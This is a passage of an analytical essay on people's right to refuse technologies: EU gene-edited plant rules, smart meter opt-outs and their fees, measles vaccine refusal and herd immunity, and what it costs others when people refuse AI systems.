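In 2026 the EU removed the right to refuse one class of plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose developers change DNA at chosen places or add genetic material from plants that could breed with the crop. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the older GM rules.

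The law divides the new plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Such a plant may have up to 20 genetic changes for each copy of its genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, could have 120. The law also limits the type of change. For example, developers who edit a plant's existing DNA may delete a stretch of any length, but may not insert or substitute more than 20 DNA letters at a time. Category 2 is for all other edited plants, including any that developers have edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit.

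| | Crops with genes from unrelated species | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can countries use the 2015 right to ban planting? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the seed have a label? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the food have a label? | Yes | Yes | No |
| May organic farmers use the plants? | No | No | No |

A farmer can therefore avoid category 1 plants by looking for "NGT-1" on the seed or checking a public database. Shoppers have no such label, so their nearest substitute is buying organic food, though organic products may contain technically unavoidable traces of category 1 plants. Countries may take steps to keep these plants out of organic farming in places with special geography, such as islands, but this power is much narrower than a right to ban them everywhere.

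Lawmakers justified the exemption partly by safety, treating the risks of category 1 plants as comparable to those of conventional ones. Another reason was that inspectors couldn't test whether a food label was accurate, because laboratories can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. This is a real difficulty, but food labels can rely on records instead. Free-range egg labels already do, since inspectors can't test an egg to find out whether the hen went outdoors. For edited plants, the records could start with the seed label.

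The EU law on new genomic techniques for plants is in force, but its main rules don't apply until July 2028. Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, reports that the European Parliament approved the law on June 17, 2026, and that it would enter into force on July 16, followed by two years of preparation.

### Opponents defend the right to choose

Critics of the EU's gene-editing law objected to the loss of choice as well as to the plants. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe complains of "invisible and undetectable" plants. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food producers, says the law drops labelling, traceability and consumer choice for most of the new plants. Austria, which had opted out of GM crops in 2015, voted against the law. The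 country's organic farming association, BIO AUSTRIA (2026), wants the government to support a legal challenge by Slovakia.

Slovakia's government approved that challenge on September 2, 2026. Prime Minister Robert Fico said that the law was once again only about business and that he feared what modified foods might do to people's health, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that more than 300 organisations, experts and public figures had called for such a case, and that an association of German organic plant breeders and others have sued separately.

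Entrenchment, in which people protest when officials narrow an existing right, seems to explain only part of this opposition. Austria fits that pattern, but Slovakia's government is leading the challenge without having had a national ban to defend. Slovakia never used the 2015 opt-out and was one of the five countries growing GM maize at the time. Opponents also object to things an opt-out wouldn't change, such as companies' patents on the new plants.

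In June 2026, opponents won a High Court case over the labelling of gene-edited organisms in England, which the government calls "precision bred". The court ruled that the government's decision not to require labels or traceability was irrational and unlawful, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the ruling could weaken the position of British negotiators, who want an exemption for gene-edited crops in talks on aligning with EU rules. Patrick Holden, one of the people who brought the case, says that eight in ten people in the UK want all GM organisms to be labelled and traceable, though people who want labels may still be unwilling to accept the labelled food.

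## Did letting households refuse smart meters defuse the opposition?

Smart electricity meters are a closer test of a guaranteed opt-out than European bans on GM crops, because each household in much of North America can refuse a meter, while a national ban decides for every farmer in the country. Where households must pay to refuse, very few have done so, and offering the choice let electricity companies keep installing meters. Organised opponents accepted the concession but asked for more.

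A smart meter records a home's electricity use at least once an hour and sends the readings to the power company, so no one has to come and read the dial. The meters also let the company restore power faster after a storm and charge different prices at different times of day. By August 2019, US companies had installed more than 70 million of them, covering over half of households, according to Shea and Bell's *Smart Meter Opt-Out Policies* (2019).

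### What people objected to

Many smart meters send their readings by radio, and in North America the most common objection was that the emissions might harm people's health. *Smart meters and public acceptance* (Hess, 2014) analysed 120 news reports about public concern in seven US states and British Columbia. Health came up in 84% of the Californian articles and 76% of the others. The next most common worry was cost in California and British Columbia, and privacy in the other six states.

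Regulators have mostly rejected the health claims. According to Shea and Bell, Maine's supreme court drew on more than 100 peer-reviewed studies and found no credible threat to health or safety. Hess took no position on the science, because fears can affect politics whether or not they are correct.

The privacy objection is easier to support. Readings taken every 15 minutes can show when people are at home and which appliances they use. Worries about bills also have some basis. Bugden and Stedman, in *A synthetic view of acceptance and engagement with smart meters*, explain that mechanical meters undercount more as they age, so an accurate replacement can raise a household's bill even when its power use hasn't increased.

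Some people objected mainly to having no say. Michigan's regulator analysed 397 public comments and found that the top issue was the wish for an opt-out, although 77% of the comments also raised health concerns.

Hess expected opt-outs to reduce opposition based on privacy more than opposition based on health, because getting its old meter back protects a household from surveillance but not from the radio waves of its neighbors' meters.

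### California offers an exit for a fee

Between 2006 and 2010, the California Public Utilities Commission authorised the state's large energy companies to replace their old meters. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which has about five million electricity customers, began installing smart meters without offering an opt-out. According to Hess, the commission was slow to respond to complaints, so local governments acted instead. Four counties, nine cities and a tribal community declared the meters illegal within their boundaries, and more than 30 other cities and towns called for a halt. More than 92,000 PG&E customers asked the company to delay their installation.

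PG&E then proposed an opt-out with an initial charge of about $270, ABC7 News reported. On February 1, 2012, the commission approved a cheaper one. Residential customers could keep an analogue meter or have one reinstalled for $75 plus $10 a month, while low-income customers would pay $10 plus $5 a month. These fees were about half what PG&E had wanted, according to New Times. Customers who did nothing would get a smart meter. A later CPUC document explains that those who refused to let the installers in would join the opt-out programme.

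PG&E told every customer about the choice in a bill insert, and wrote to and phoned people on the delay list. After about two months, roughly 15,100 customers had opted out, according to Greentech Media's *Smart Meter Opt-Out*. That was 0.3% of PG&E's electricity customers and a tenth of the 150,000 it had originally forecast. About 6,800 people on the delay list had called to ask for a smart meter.

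Fewer than a third of the people on PG&E's delay list had responded. More than 60,000 people who had asked for a delay didn't reply, and PG&E planned to scrap the list on May 1 and install their smart meters. Greentech Media suggests that some people want a choice even if they don't use it, which fits the experiments in which people paid to keep control of a decision. But opting out cost $195 in the first year, so some of these people may have disliked the meter as much as ever and decided that refusing wasn't worth the money.

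The early count probably understates how many people eventually refused. According to the CPUC, PG&E later forecast about 54,000 opt-outs by 2014, down from 148,500 in its first proposal. That forecast, made for setting budgets, equals about 1% of its electricity customers. Most participating companies in an industry webcast covered by Utility Dive also reported opt-out rates of barely 1%.

Refusal was more common where it was free. The table uses Hess's figures for 2013, apart from the Californian count from 2012.

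| State | Price of refusing | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Free | 4% opted out |
| Maryland | Free | 3% asked for a delay |
| Maine | $40, then $12 a month | 1% opted out |
| Nevada | $53, then $9 a month | 0.6% were on a postponement list |
| California (PG&E) | $75, then $10 a month | 0.3% opted out in two months |

It's impossible to tell exactly how much a fee deters people by comparing five states that differ in many other ways. But if PG&E's customers had opted out at the same rate as Vermont's, about 200,000 would have done so, more than the company originally forecast. The low number of opt-outs in California is therefore weak evidence that Californians had come to accept the meters.

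### Campaigners move on to new demands

In California, the next demand was that communities be allowed to opt out on behalf of all their residents. Eight local governments, including Marin and Santa Cruz counties, took part in a second round of proceedings on the question. In a draft, *Decision Regarding SmartMeter Opt-Out Provisions*, the judge in charge of the case, Yip-Kikugawa (2014), denied this option to local governments and homeowners' associations, and the commission did the same in its final decision that December. A town-wide opt-out would have taken the meters away from residents who wanted them, and residents who didn't want them could already opt out individually.

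That answer did not help people who feared their neighbours' meters. The commission had excluded health issues from the second round, and a campaign group, the Center for Electrosmog Prevention, challenged that exclusion in its *Application for Rehearing of Decision 14-12-078*.

Opposition in Maine developed similarly. In 2011, opponents argued before the state's regulator that compulsory installation violated their property rights, and won an opt-out with a fee. They challenged the fee in the state supreme court, which sided with the regulator but told it to address health and safety. By 2013 they were supporting one bill to make opting out free and another to bring back mechanical meters for everyone. Hess concluded that opposition may ease somewhat after an opt-out but tends to move on to related issues.

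His evidence stops in 2013, when most of these opt-outs were a year or two old. Later signs suggest that the dispute narrowed but did not end. Between 2016 and 2019, legislators in at least 17 states introduced opt-out bills, most of which would have let people refuse for free. Few of the bills passed. In California, PG&E's *SmartMeter™ opt-out program* page still lists the 2012 fees, except that the monthly charge now stops after three years.

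More than 40 Californian local governments acted against smart meters before households could opt out, and eight pursued a community opt-out afterwards. This drop may overstate the decline in opposition, because arguing a case before a regulator takes months, whereas a resolution can be passed in one evening. Some of the other governments may have stayed unhappy but decided not to spend money on a case.

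Opposition might also have faded without an opt-out, as people got used to the meters. Bugden and Stedman surveyed 609 homeowners in Ithaca, New York, before a rollout there in 2017. Familiarity with smart meters and concern about climate change were most strongly linked to acceptance. Bugden and Stedman also cite work on energy projects in which acceptance starts high, dips while the project is being imposed on a place, and recovers once it is running. Since regulators tend to grant opt-outs during the dip, the opt-outs may contribute little to a recovery soon afterwards.

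### Late exits, no exits and prior consent

British Columbia's government gave the public less say than California's. It set a 2012 deadline for installing smart meters, kept the province's independent regulator from reviewing the project, and backed a publicly owned company, BC Hydro, that allowed no opt-out. Opponents put locks on their old meters. BC Hydro wrote to say it would break the locks, and the letters caused a wider outcry. By 2013, 59 municipalities had passed resolutions calling for a moratorium or an opt-out.

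In January 2013, BC Hydro promised not to install the last 85,000 meters without the homeowners' permission. It had already installed 1.7 million, about 95% of the total, and it refused to remove any of them. The promise helped people who had physically resisted or happened to be scheduled late, but not those who had complied. That July, a customer who had a smart meter and feared for her health sued and invited others to join her.

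BC Hydro then began charging people who kept their old meters. The *Smart Meter Opt-Out-Chart* (2024), an exhibit in a Missouri regulatory case, lists a charge of C$32.40 a month, or almost C$390 a year. Customers who have a smart meter with the radio switched off pay C$20 a month. Anyone who turns an installer away can be charged C$65 for the failed visit, and customers who already have a working smart meter can't choose another kind.

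A 2008 Pennsylvania law requires the largest electric companies to install smart meters throughout their territories and doesn't let customers opt out. Some customers who feared the meters' radio emissions fought this in court for years, until the state's supreme court confirmed in 2022 that the law gave them no general right to refuse. Near-universal installation in Pennsylvania therefore doesn't show that customers accepted the meters.

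New Hampshire requires customers to opt in to smart meters rather than opt out. A utility needs a customer's written consent before it installs one, and people who keep the old meter pay nothing extra. A household that never responds to the request therefore keeps its old meter whether or not it objects to the new one. In 2016, legislators considered a bill to let utilities charge people who declined, but it failed.

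### Europe and Australia

The Dutch government first planned to make smart meters compulsory and have them send readings every 15 minutes. The country's data protection authority found that this broke privacy rules. The government changed the plan to daily readings, with more frequent ones only if the customer agreed, but the Senate still refused to pass a compulsory scheme in 2009. The law that followed let households refuse the meter or have it stop transmitting. By the early 2020s, more than four in five Dutch households had a smart meter. The government had dropped compulsion and reduced data collection at about the same time, so this uptake can't be attributed to the right to refuse alone.

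Britain also gave up on compulsion, but its rollout was slow. The government had planned to put a smart meter in every home by 2020. Energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool says in the University of Sussex's *'Confusion and resistance' slows down UK smart meter rollout* (2017) that ministers had to backtrack on making this obligatory. A year into the rollout, only 7% of homes had the meters. Sovacool and his colleagues blamed apathy and confusion, especially among vulnerable people, more than organised resistance. Removing compulsion doesn't give apathetic households a reason to book an installation. By mid-2025, five years after the original deadline, about two-thirds of British meters were smart.

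People in France argued for years over whether they had a right to refuse. Enedis, which runs most of the electricity network, claimed that customers had a legal duty to accept its Linky meter. The Connexion's *Bordeaux court rules Linky electricity meters not obligatory* reports that a judge found no such duty in the European directive, law and decree Enedis relied on. Hundreds of town councils also tried to keep the meters out, until France's highest administrative court ruled in 2019 that they had no power to do so. Despite the bitter dispute, Enedis had installed Linky meters in about nine out of ten homes by the end of 2021.

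Australian customers in the national electricity market, which covers the eastern and southern states, lost the right to refuse smart meters on June 1, 2025. More than seven million already had one by then, and the regulator wants one in every property by 2030. CHOICE's *Smart meter opt-out officially ends in June* (2025) describes customers who were unhappy at having no choice. Their retailers varied in how strictly they applied the rule. One customer persuaded a retailer to wait, while another filled in the opt-out form enclosed with the retailer's letter, then learned that the company would enforce the deadline anyway.

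Many of the Australian complaints were about money. Some customers found new charges on their bills after getting a smart meter, including higher prices based on peak demand. The regulator banned retailers from adding such charges without consent in the first two years after an installation, but only from December 2025, six months after the right to refuse ended. Reactance may explain some of the anger at losing the choice, but CHOICE was writing two months before the deadline, and the unexpected bills would have annoyed people anyway.

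Austrians can refuse some of a smart meter's functions, but they have no right to a mechanical meter instead, as Friends of Energy's *Smart Meter* explains. If a customer opts out, the network company must switch off the functions that let it cut or limit power remotely, and may collect readings only for billing. This partial opt-out hasn't satisfied opponents. One customer refused to let the network company replace an old meter, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on November 5, 2026. Härting (2026), in the legal podcast *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 200*, describes the outcome as a legal duty to tolerate the smart meter.

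The ruling didn't end the Austrian dispute. The opponents' lawyer has promised to fight on, and some privacy questions remain open, according to Heute's *Gericht weist Smart-Meter-Rebellen in Schranken* (2026). Three weeks before the judgment, the Vienna branch of the FPÖ (2026), a right-wing party in opposition there, demanded an end to compulsory installation and objected to a plan to collect 15-minute readings from more households starting in January 2027. Opponents who had been told that the meter would reveal little about them if they opted out could cite that plan as a reason to want the old device.

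### Does the lack of an opt-out cause protest?

Hess suggests that opposition may be stronger where companies install smart meters quickly and give people no way to refuse. This fits what happened in British Columbia, California and Maine, where protest grew while the meters were compulsory and officials eventually offered an opt-out.

Hess presents this as a hypothesis for others to investigate, and his study can't establish it. He chose seven states because each had adopted an opt-out, and added British Columbia because it had Canada's most active movement and had adopted an opt-out after a long campaign. To know whether compulsion causes protest, we would also need to study places that made meters compulsory without provoking protest. Selecting places that have opt-outs tends to exclude these cases, because officials who face no protest have little reason to offer an opt-out.

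Idaho seems to be such a place. Its regulator has turned down requests to allow opt-outs, according to Shea and Bell, yet Hess found only scattered individual objections there and no organised movement. He thinks this may be because Idaho Power's meters send their readings through wires instead of by radio, and only four times a day. If he is right, some of the anger in California may have been about radio signals, and wired meters might have prevented more of it than an opt-out did.

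Party politics also complicates the comparison. In the United States, groups in the right-wing Tea Party movement attacked smart meters, which people associated with the Obama administration. In British Columbia, a right-leaning government promoted them and the left-leaning opposition took up the complaints. Hess suspects that parties out of power adopt the issue whatever their ideology, and the FPÖ has since done so in Vienna. If so, protest could depend as much on how close the next election is as on whether people can refuse the meters.

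A better test would follow one company that introduced an opt-out in some districts before others, with the same meters and bills in all of them. If complaints and campaign membership fell first in the districts that got the opt-out early, the opt-out would be the likely cause. Comparing whole states can't isolate its effect, because their companies, technologies and governments also differ.

### A fair charge or a penalty?

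Companies say the opt-out fees cover the cost of sending someone to read the remaining old meters. Most of California's energy companies argued that customers who opt out should pay all of this cost. Southern California Gas, for example, proposed charging $126 to keep an old meter and $24 a month after that.

The Aglet Consumer Alliance, a Californian consumer group, replied that a typical household spent about $100 a month on energy, so such charges could raise bills substantially. The group also thought high fees were unfair to people who "never wanted smart meters in the first place". The CPUC accepted that people who refused smart meters should pay towards the costs, but capped the fees to avoid unreasonably deterring them from refusing. The CPUC's *Annual Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2015) explains that the commission ended the monthly charge after three years to lessen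 the burden, and that all customers would share the later costs.

Campaigners objected to charging any opt-out fee, as well as to its size. The commission had concluded that customers should be free to opt out "for any reason, or for no reason", and EMF Safety Network (2019) argued that letting them keep analogue meters without extra fees would be consistent with this. Part of the disagreement is over the baseline. The company compares the cost of serving a refuser with that of serving a neighbour whose meter reports automatically, while the refuser remembers when the normal bill covered a monthly visit from a meter reader.

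Fees also vary more than one would expect if companies were only passing on the cost of similar work. Monthly charges in the United States mostly ranged from about $9 to $32 in 2019, and one-off charges from $27 to $171. In Ohio, FirstEnergy charges $28.29 a month, or about $340 a year, as Buduson reports in *Don't want to switch to a smart meter?* (2026). Long rural routes and small numbers of refusers can raise costs, but regulators have sometimes found that companies asked for too much. Arizona Public Service proposed $30 a month, and its regulator approved $5. In 2014, Québec's regulator ordered Hydro-Québec to cut its fees by nearly 60%.

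An opt-out fee can keep a dispute going because it gives opponents a complaint that doesn't depend on contested science. A politician who hesitates to endorse claims about radio waves can safely object to a charge on an electricity bill. After Detroit Edison announced its opt-out charges, Michigan's attorney general called them excessive, and campaigners challenged them in court. Iowa's regulator avoided this quarrel in 2019 by requiring one company to let residential customers refuse smart meters at no extra charge, at least until the company next requested a fee.

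Letting households refuse for free carries a different risk, which is that refusals will soar as they did when England made its vaccination exemption easy to get. Hess warned that more customers might want to opt out of smart meters if it cost them nothing. Vermont's 4% refusal rate suggests that free refusal need not lead to a surge, though that figure dates from only a year after the state abolished fees.

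North Carolina's regulator has tried to charge customers who mildly prefer to refuse a smart meter while exempting those with serious worries. Since 2018, it has waived the fees of $150 upfront and $11.75 a month for customers with a notarised doctor's note about health problems related to the meters. These customers have to persuade a doctor, much as English parents once had to persuade a magistrate.

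## When does one person's refusal become a cost to others?

A household that keeps its old electricity meter may add a few cents to its neighbours' bills, but a family that refuses the measles vaccine can help an outbreak take hold in a school. The way a technology produces its benefit determines how much harm a refusal does and how many people can refuse before anyone else notices.

### How many people can refuse a measles vaccine?

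Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, give the usual range for measles as 12 to 18. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects only R0 × (1 − v) others. Outbreaks die out when that number is below 1, so the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R0. Some vaccinated people don't become immune, which raises the share who need the vaccine:

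required coverage = (1 − 1/R0) / E,

where E is the vaccine's effectiveness. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* applies the same formula to another disease. Two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective, so required coverage is 94.5% if R0 is 12 (0.917 / 0.97) and 97.4% if R0 is 18 (0.944 / 0.97). That leaves room for roughly 3% to 5% of people to go without. The margin is sensitive to the assumptions. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* assumes 95% effectiveness, and at an R0 of 19 its required coverage is above 99%.

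Refusers share this margin with babies too young for the vaccine, people with medical reasons to avoid it and children who missed appointments. In 2022–23, 6.9% of US kindergartners hadn't completed their measles vaccinations, already more than the margin allows.

The harm from one more refusal also depends on how many people have already refused. Suppose R0 is 15. At 98% vaccination coverage, each case infects 0.74 others on average, so one imported case leads to about four cases, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.74)). At 97% coverage, the total is about nine. At 96%, each case infects slightly more than one other person on average, so the outbreak can keep growing.

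### Safe averages and unsafe schools

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose instead that a town has ten schools with 500 pupils each, that pupils mix only within their own school, and that 150 pupils (3%) are unvaccinated. If every school has 15 unvaccinated pupils, each measles case infects an average of 0.89 others and outbreaks fade. If all 150 attend one school, 30% of its pupils are unvaccinated and each case there initially infects an average of 4.8 others, although the town's coverage is still 97%. Most of the children who fall ill will be unvaccinated, but about ten of that school's 350 vaccinated pupils are also at risk because the vaccine didn't work for them.

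Truelove and colleagues simulated this problem in populations of 100,000 people, of whom 95% were immune to a disease with an R0 of 15. When the unprotected people were scattered at random, a single imported case almost never caused an outbreak, defined as infection of at least 5% of the unprotected people. In the most clustered version, an unprotected person's closest neighbours were about twice as likely as average to be unprotected, and an imported case caused an outbreak 23% of the time.

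That degree of clustering raised the share of people who had to be immune from 93.3% to between 94.6% and 96.3%, depending on how far from home people usually met others. With a 97% effective vaccine, between 97.5% and 99.3% of people would have to be vaccinated. The share who could refuse would fall from nearly 4% to between 0.7% and 2.5%.

Real communities can be far more clustered than the simulated ones. In 2014, 380 people caught measles in an outbreak in a large Amish community in Ohio. Vaccination coverage there may have been as low as 8%, compared with more than 92% among kindergartners statewide. Dutch parents can found and choose schools that match their convictions, which concentrates unvaccinated children in some schools, according to *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands*. The Netherlands has had repeated outbreaks of measles, mumps and rubella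 despite some of the highest average coverage in Europe. A national cap on exemptions would not solve this problem, because the risk of an outbreak depends on the share of unvaccinated children in each school.

### The vaccination game

Even if every parent trusted the vaccine, coverage could end up too low. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, analysed vaccination as a game, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. A self-interested parent weighs the risk of the vaccine against the chance of infection multiplied by the harm it would do. As more families vaccinate, the chance of infection falls towards zero, while the vaccine's risk stays the same. At some point below the herd-immunity threshold, vaccinating stops being worthwhile for the next family, and coverage settles there.

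A simple version of the game shows how far below the threshold that point is. Assume that the vaccine always works and that the disease circulates at a steady level. Let r be the perceived risk of the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of catching the disease. Coverage settles where the chance of infection equals r, which is at

1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − r)).

With an R0 of 15, the vaccination threshold for eliminating the disease is 93.3%. If parents think the vaccine is 1% as dangerous as the disease, coverage settles less than a tenth of a point below that threshold. If they think it is half as dangerous, coverage settles at 86.7%, and at 80% as dangerous, it settles at 66.7%. Self-interest can therefore keep a disease from disappearing, but the shortfall is large only when parents exaggerate the vaccine's danger.

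Where measles has become rare, vaccination coverage could also drop further than the formula implies, because parents may see no danger until an outbreak begins. Bauch and Earn predicted that coverage would be relatively hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even if fears had greatly eased.

Smallpox seems to contradict the theory, because health workers eradicated it even though vaccination was voluntary in many places. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) offers an explanation. In its model, people decide each day whether to get vaccinated, based on whether any of their close contacts are ill. They believe that smallpox kills 30% of the people who catch it and that the vaccine, which works 95% of the time, kills one in 1,000. Getting vaccinated is then worthwhile if the chance of catching smallpox from a sick contact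 that day is above about 0.35%.

In the model, when people have ten contacts each and a 2% daily chance of catching the disease from a sick contact, they vaccinate as soon as a contact falls ill, and the outbreak soon runs out of people to infect. If the same overall risk is spread over 60 or more contacts, one sick contact is no longer enough to persuade them, and the disease can keep spreading. Smallpox usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact, whereas measles can linger in the air. The model fits the rush for vaccination during Gloucester's deadly smallpox epidemic of 1896.

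### Are real refusers free-riders?

People free-ride when an experiment shows them how their risk depends on others' choices. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students play 24 rounds of a game in groups of eight to ten. Players could spend points, which were worth money, on a vaccine that halved their risk of infection. They saw a table showing how everyone's risk fell as more of the group vaccinated. A player's probability of vaccinating fell by 19 percentage points as the share of others who had vaccinated in the previous round rose from zero to 100%. A purely selfish player would have reacted much more strongly, because the vaccine was worthless if everyone else had it.

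Nobody in that game had a reason to distrust the vaccine or to copy their friends. Outside the laboratory, high coverage seems to attract more people than it puts off. Verelst, Kessels and colleagues (2021), in *No Such Thing as a Free-Rider?*, asked 4,802 people in the UK, France and Belgium to choose between pairs of hypothetical vaccines. Both adults choosing for themselves and parents choosing for a child preferred vaccines that more of the population, and more of their own family and friends, had already taken. Since every choice was between two vaccines, the experiment provides little evidence about people who would refuse both. But Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, found that the stated intention to get a flu vaccine rose among 1,365 UK adults when they read that coverage was 65% or more. This result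 combines the urge to follow the crowd with any temptation to free-ride, so some of them may still have felt that temptation.

Parents who refuse vaccines mostly say they are worried about safety. In a survey of more than 2,700 US parents by KFF (2025), a health research organisation, and The Washington Post, 16% had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than flu or COVID-19. Of those parents, 67% gave concern about side effects as a major reason, and 53% did not trust that vaccines were safe. *Parental compliance and reasons for COVID-19 Vaccination among American children* found similar worries among 9,998 parents unwilling to give their children a COVID-19 vaccine, with 47% mentioning side effects and 44% saying it was too new. A research review described in *Listening to vaccine refusers* found only one article out of 38 that cited conscious free-riding as a reason for refusal.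 Some parents had other grievances, such as doctors who dismissed their questions.

People may rely on others without admitting or realising it. In the KFF survey, 51% of the parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine said a major reason was that they didn't think all the recommended ones were necessary. A vaccine can seem unnecessary because other families' vaccinations have made the disease rare. In *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012) suggest that this partly explains vaccine scares, since even an imaginary risk seems large compared with that of a disease people rarely see.

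Philosophers disagree about whether to call such parents free-riders. Bradley and Navin (2021), in *Vaccine Refusal Is Not Free Riding*, argue that the label doesn't fit what most refusers believe or want. Some followers of the philosopher Rudolf Steiner, for example, think measles helps a child develop. *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding* points out that these parents don't regard avoiding the disease as a benefit. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding* defends the label, arguing that free-riding can be unfair without matching the pattern of incentives Bradley and Navin have in mind.

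Parents' motives for refusing a vaccine don't change how the virus spreads, but they do affect which policies might work. A modest fee for an exemption might persuade a parent who is relying on others to vaccinate, but one who believes the vaccine is dangerous will see the fee as a fine for protecting a child. Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, likewise conclude that models of strategic behaviour are less useful where mistrust is the main cause of refusal.

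### The cost of running two systems

Refusing a smart meter has no comparable threshold, because the neighbours' meters go on working. The cost comes from what PG&E calls having to "maintain two meter-reading systems". Suppose the old system costs a fixed amount F each year for vehicles and software, plus v for every household that keeps its old meter. With n refusers, the cost per refuser is

F/n + v,

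which rises as refusers become fewer. The table shows a hypothetical company with a million customers, where F is $600,000 a year and v is $60. It compares a fee of $120 a year with free refusal.

| Refusers | Cost per refuser | Left for others to pay, with fee | Left for others to pay, if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $660 | $540,000 | $660,000 |
| 5,000 | $180 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 10,000 | $120 | $0 | $1.2 million |
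| 40,000 | $75 | Surplus of $1.8 million | $3 million |

If refusers pay the fee, other customers pay the most when few people refuse, because each refuser pays more than v but together they don't cover F. If refusal is free, each additional refuser adds $60 to the total bill, but 40,000 refusers would still cost the average customer only $3 a year. Regulators could also make shareholders pay part of the cost, which the CPUC left open as an option when it approved PG&E's opt-out.

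The fixed cost may be smaller in practice than in this example. A later CPUC document from California's opt-out case attributes the cost mainly to the number of refusers. If most of the cost is v, the cost per refuser, then serving a few refusers costs little. The commission also required the companies to track the fees they collected against the programme's actual costs (CPUC, 2014).

A fee can also fall on people who never decided to refuse. Newsday reports that Long Island's power authority approved a charge of $11.40 a month for about 5,000 customers who had formally opted out of smart meters. It also applied the charge to 14,700 "presumptive" refusers who hadn't responded to attempts to contact them. About three-quarters of those facing the charge may therefore not have meant to refuse.

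### Waiting for a human

A human alternative to AI can cost other people time. As an illustration, imagine a benefits office where software handles most claims and one member of staff handles the claims of everyone who refuses it. People arrive at random, and some cases take longer than others. If the member of staff can complete μ cases an hour on average and λ people arrive, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to completion as

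1 / (μ − λ) hours.

If a member of staff can handle 10 cases an hour and six people arrive each hour, each person spends an average of 15 minutes waiting and being served. If nine people arrive each hour, the average rises to an hour. A 50% increase in arrivals therefore makes the visit four times as long, even though the member of staff still has some idle time. If ten or more people arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit.

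Most of the extra delay falls on other people. Each additional person adds about 22 minutes to everyone else's total waiting time when six people an hour are already arriving, and nine hours when nine an hour are. Some of those who wait may not have refused anything, such as claimants whose cases the software can't handle.

Whether refusers are to blame depends on the baseline. If all nine people an hour saw a human before the office introduced AI, and three of them switched to the software, the other six saved 45 minutes each. If those three later change their minds, they only restore the old wait. But if the office cuts its human capacity from ten cases an hour to four because it expects few refusals, three refusers an hour will spend an average of an hour each in the system, and management's staffing decision will have caused the delay.

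### Gaps in the data

Refusals can also affect what an AI system learns. Suppose 200 of an employer's 1,000 applicants have had a career break, and half of them refuse AI screening, while everyone else accepts it. If the employer retrains its software only on the applicants who accepted, people with career breaks make up 11% of the data instead of 20%. The software may then be less accurate for people with career breaks, including the 100 who accepted screening.

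*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) warns that data collected after people opt out could mislead anyone who uses it to retrain a model. One remedy is to give under-represented groups more weight. For example, the employer could count each remaining applicant with a career break twice, but that works only if these applicants resemble those who opted out. The paper calls this an open problem and doesn't estimate how large the bias is in practice.

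*I Prefer not to Say* (2022) tested a narrower kind of refusal, in which people use a system but withhold one optional piece of information. A model trained with a method designed to protect people who withhold it was about as accurate for those who shared it as a model that had everyone's information. So withholding data doesn't have to make a system worse for others. The result doesn't cover people who are missing from the data entirely, like the applicants in the example.

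An organisation can avoid some of this conflict by letting people choose separately whether AI is used on them and whether their data is used to train it. A patient might want software to check a scan but not want the company to keep the image. If the software was trained on other patients' scans, that patient is free-riding slightly, though one missing image among millions makes little difference.

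### Which uses of AI fit which pattern?

Few uses of AI depend on a threshold as sharp as the one for herd immunity. Fraud detection comes close, because fraudsters would be the first to refuse software that checks card payments. Even a few such refusals could defeat the system, and honest customers would pay for the losses. A contact-tracing app loses its value more gradually as people refuse it. It detects a contact only if both people use it, so if users and non-users mix at random, 80% uptake covers 64% of contacts and 60% uptake covers 36%.

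An organisation has to pay for two systems when it keeps an older process going for people who opt out, such as paper forms alongside an automated application. Queues are more likely at helplines and benefits offices, where people who opt out need the same staff as other people. Hiring can involve both problems, and applicants also compete for the same jobs. If human assessors are more lenient than the software, an applicant who opts out may take a place from one who didn't. Gaps in the data are a greater risk for medical and credit-scoring systems, since they may already have few examples of some groups.

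People who accept a technology sometimes harm those who refuse it. Ntais and Talias describe how low-risk people who leave an insurance pool raise the average cost of those who stay. Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers, half of whom cost it $200 a year and half $1,000, and charges everyone the average of $600. It then offers a cheaper policy to drivers who let AI monitor them, and 25 of the low-cost drivers switch. The average cost of the remaining 75 rises to $733. A careful driver who refuses monitoring for privacy now pays $133 more because others accepted it.

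Many refusals harm nobody else. Someone who turns off AI summaries in a search engine or declines an AI writing assistant doesn't use up staff time or weaken anyone's protection, and may save the company some computing. The effect on others is less clear when a patient asks a doctor not to use AI to take notes. Other patients aren't affected if the doctor can write the notes just as quickly, but they will wait longer if each appointment takes an extra three minutes.

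## Which uses of AI can people refuse today, and how many do?

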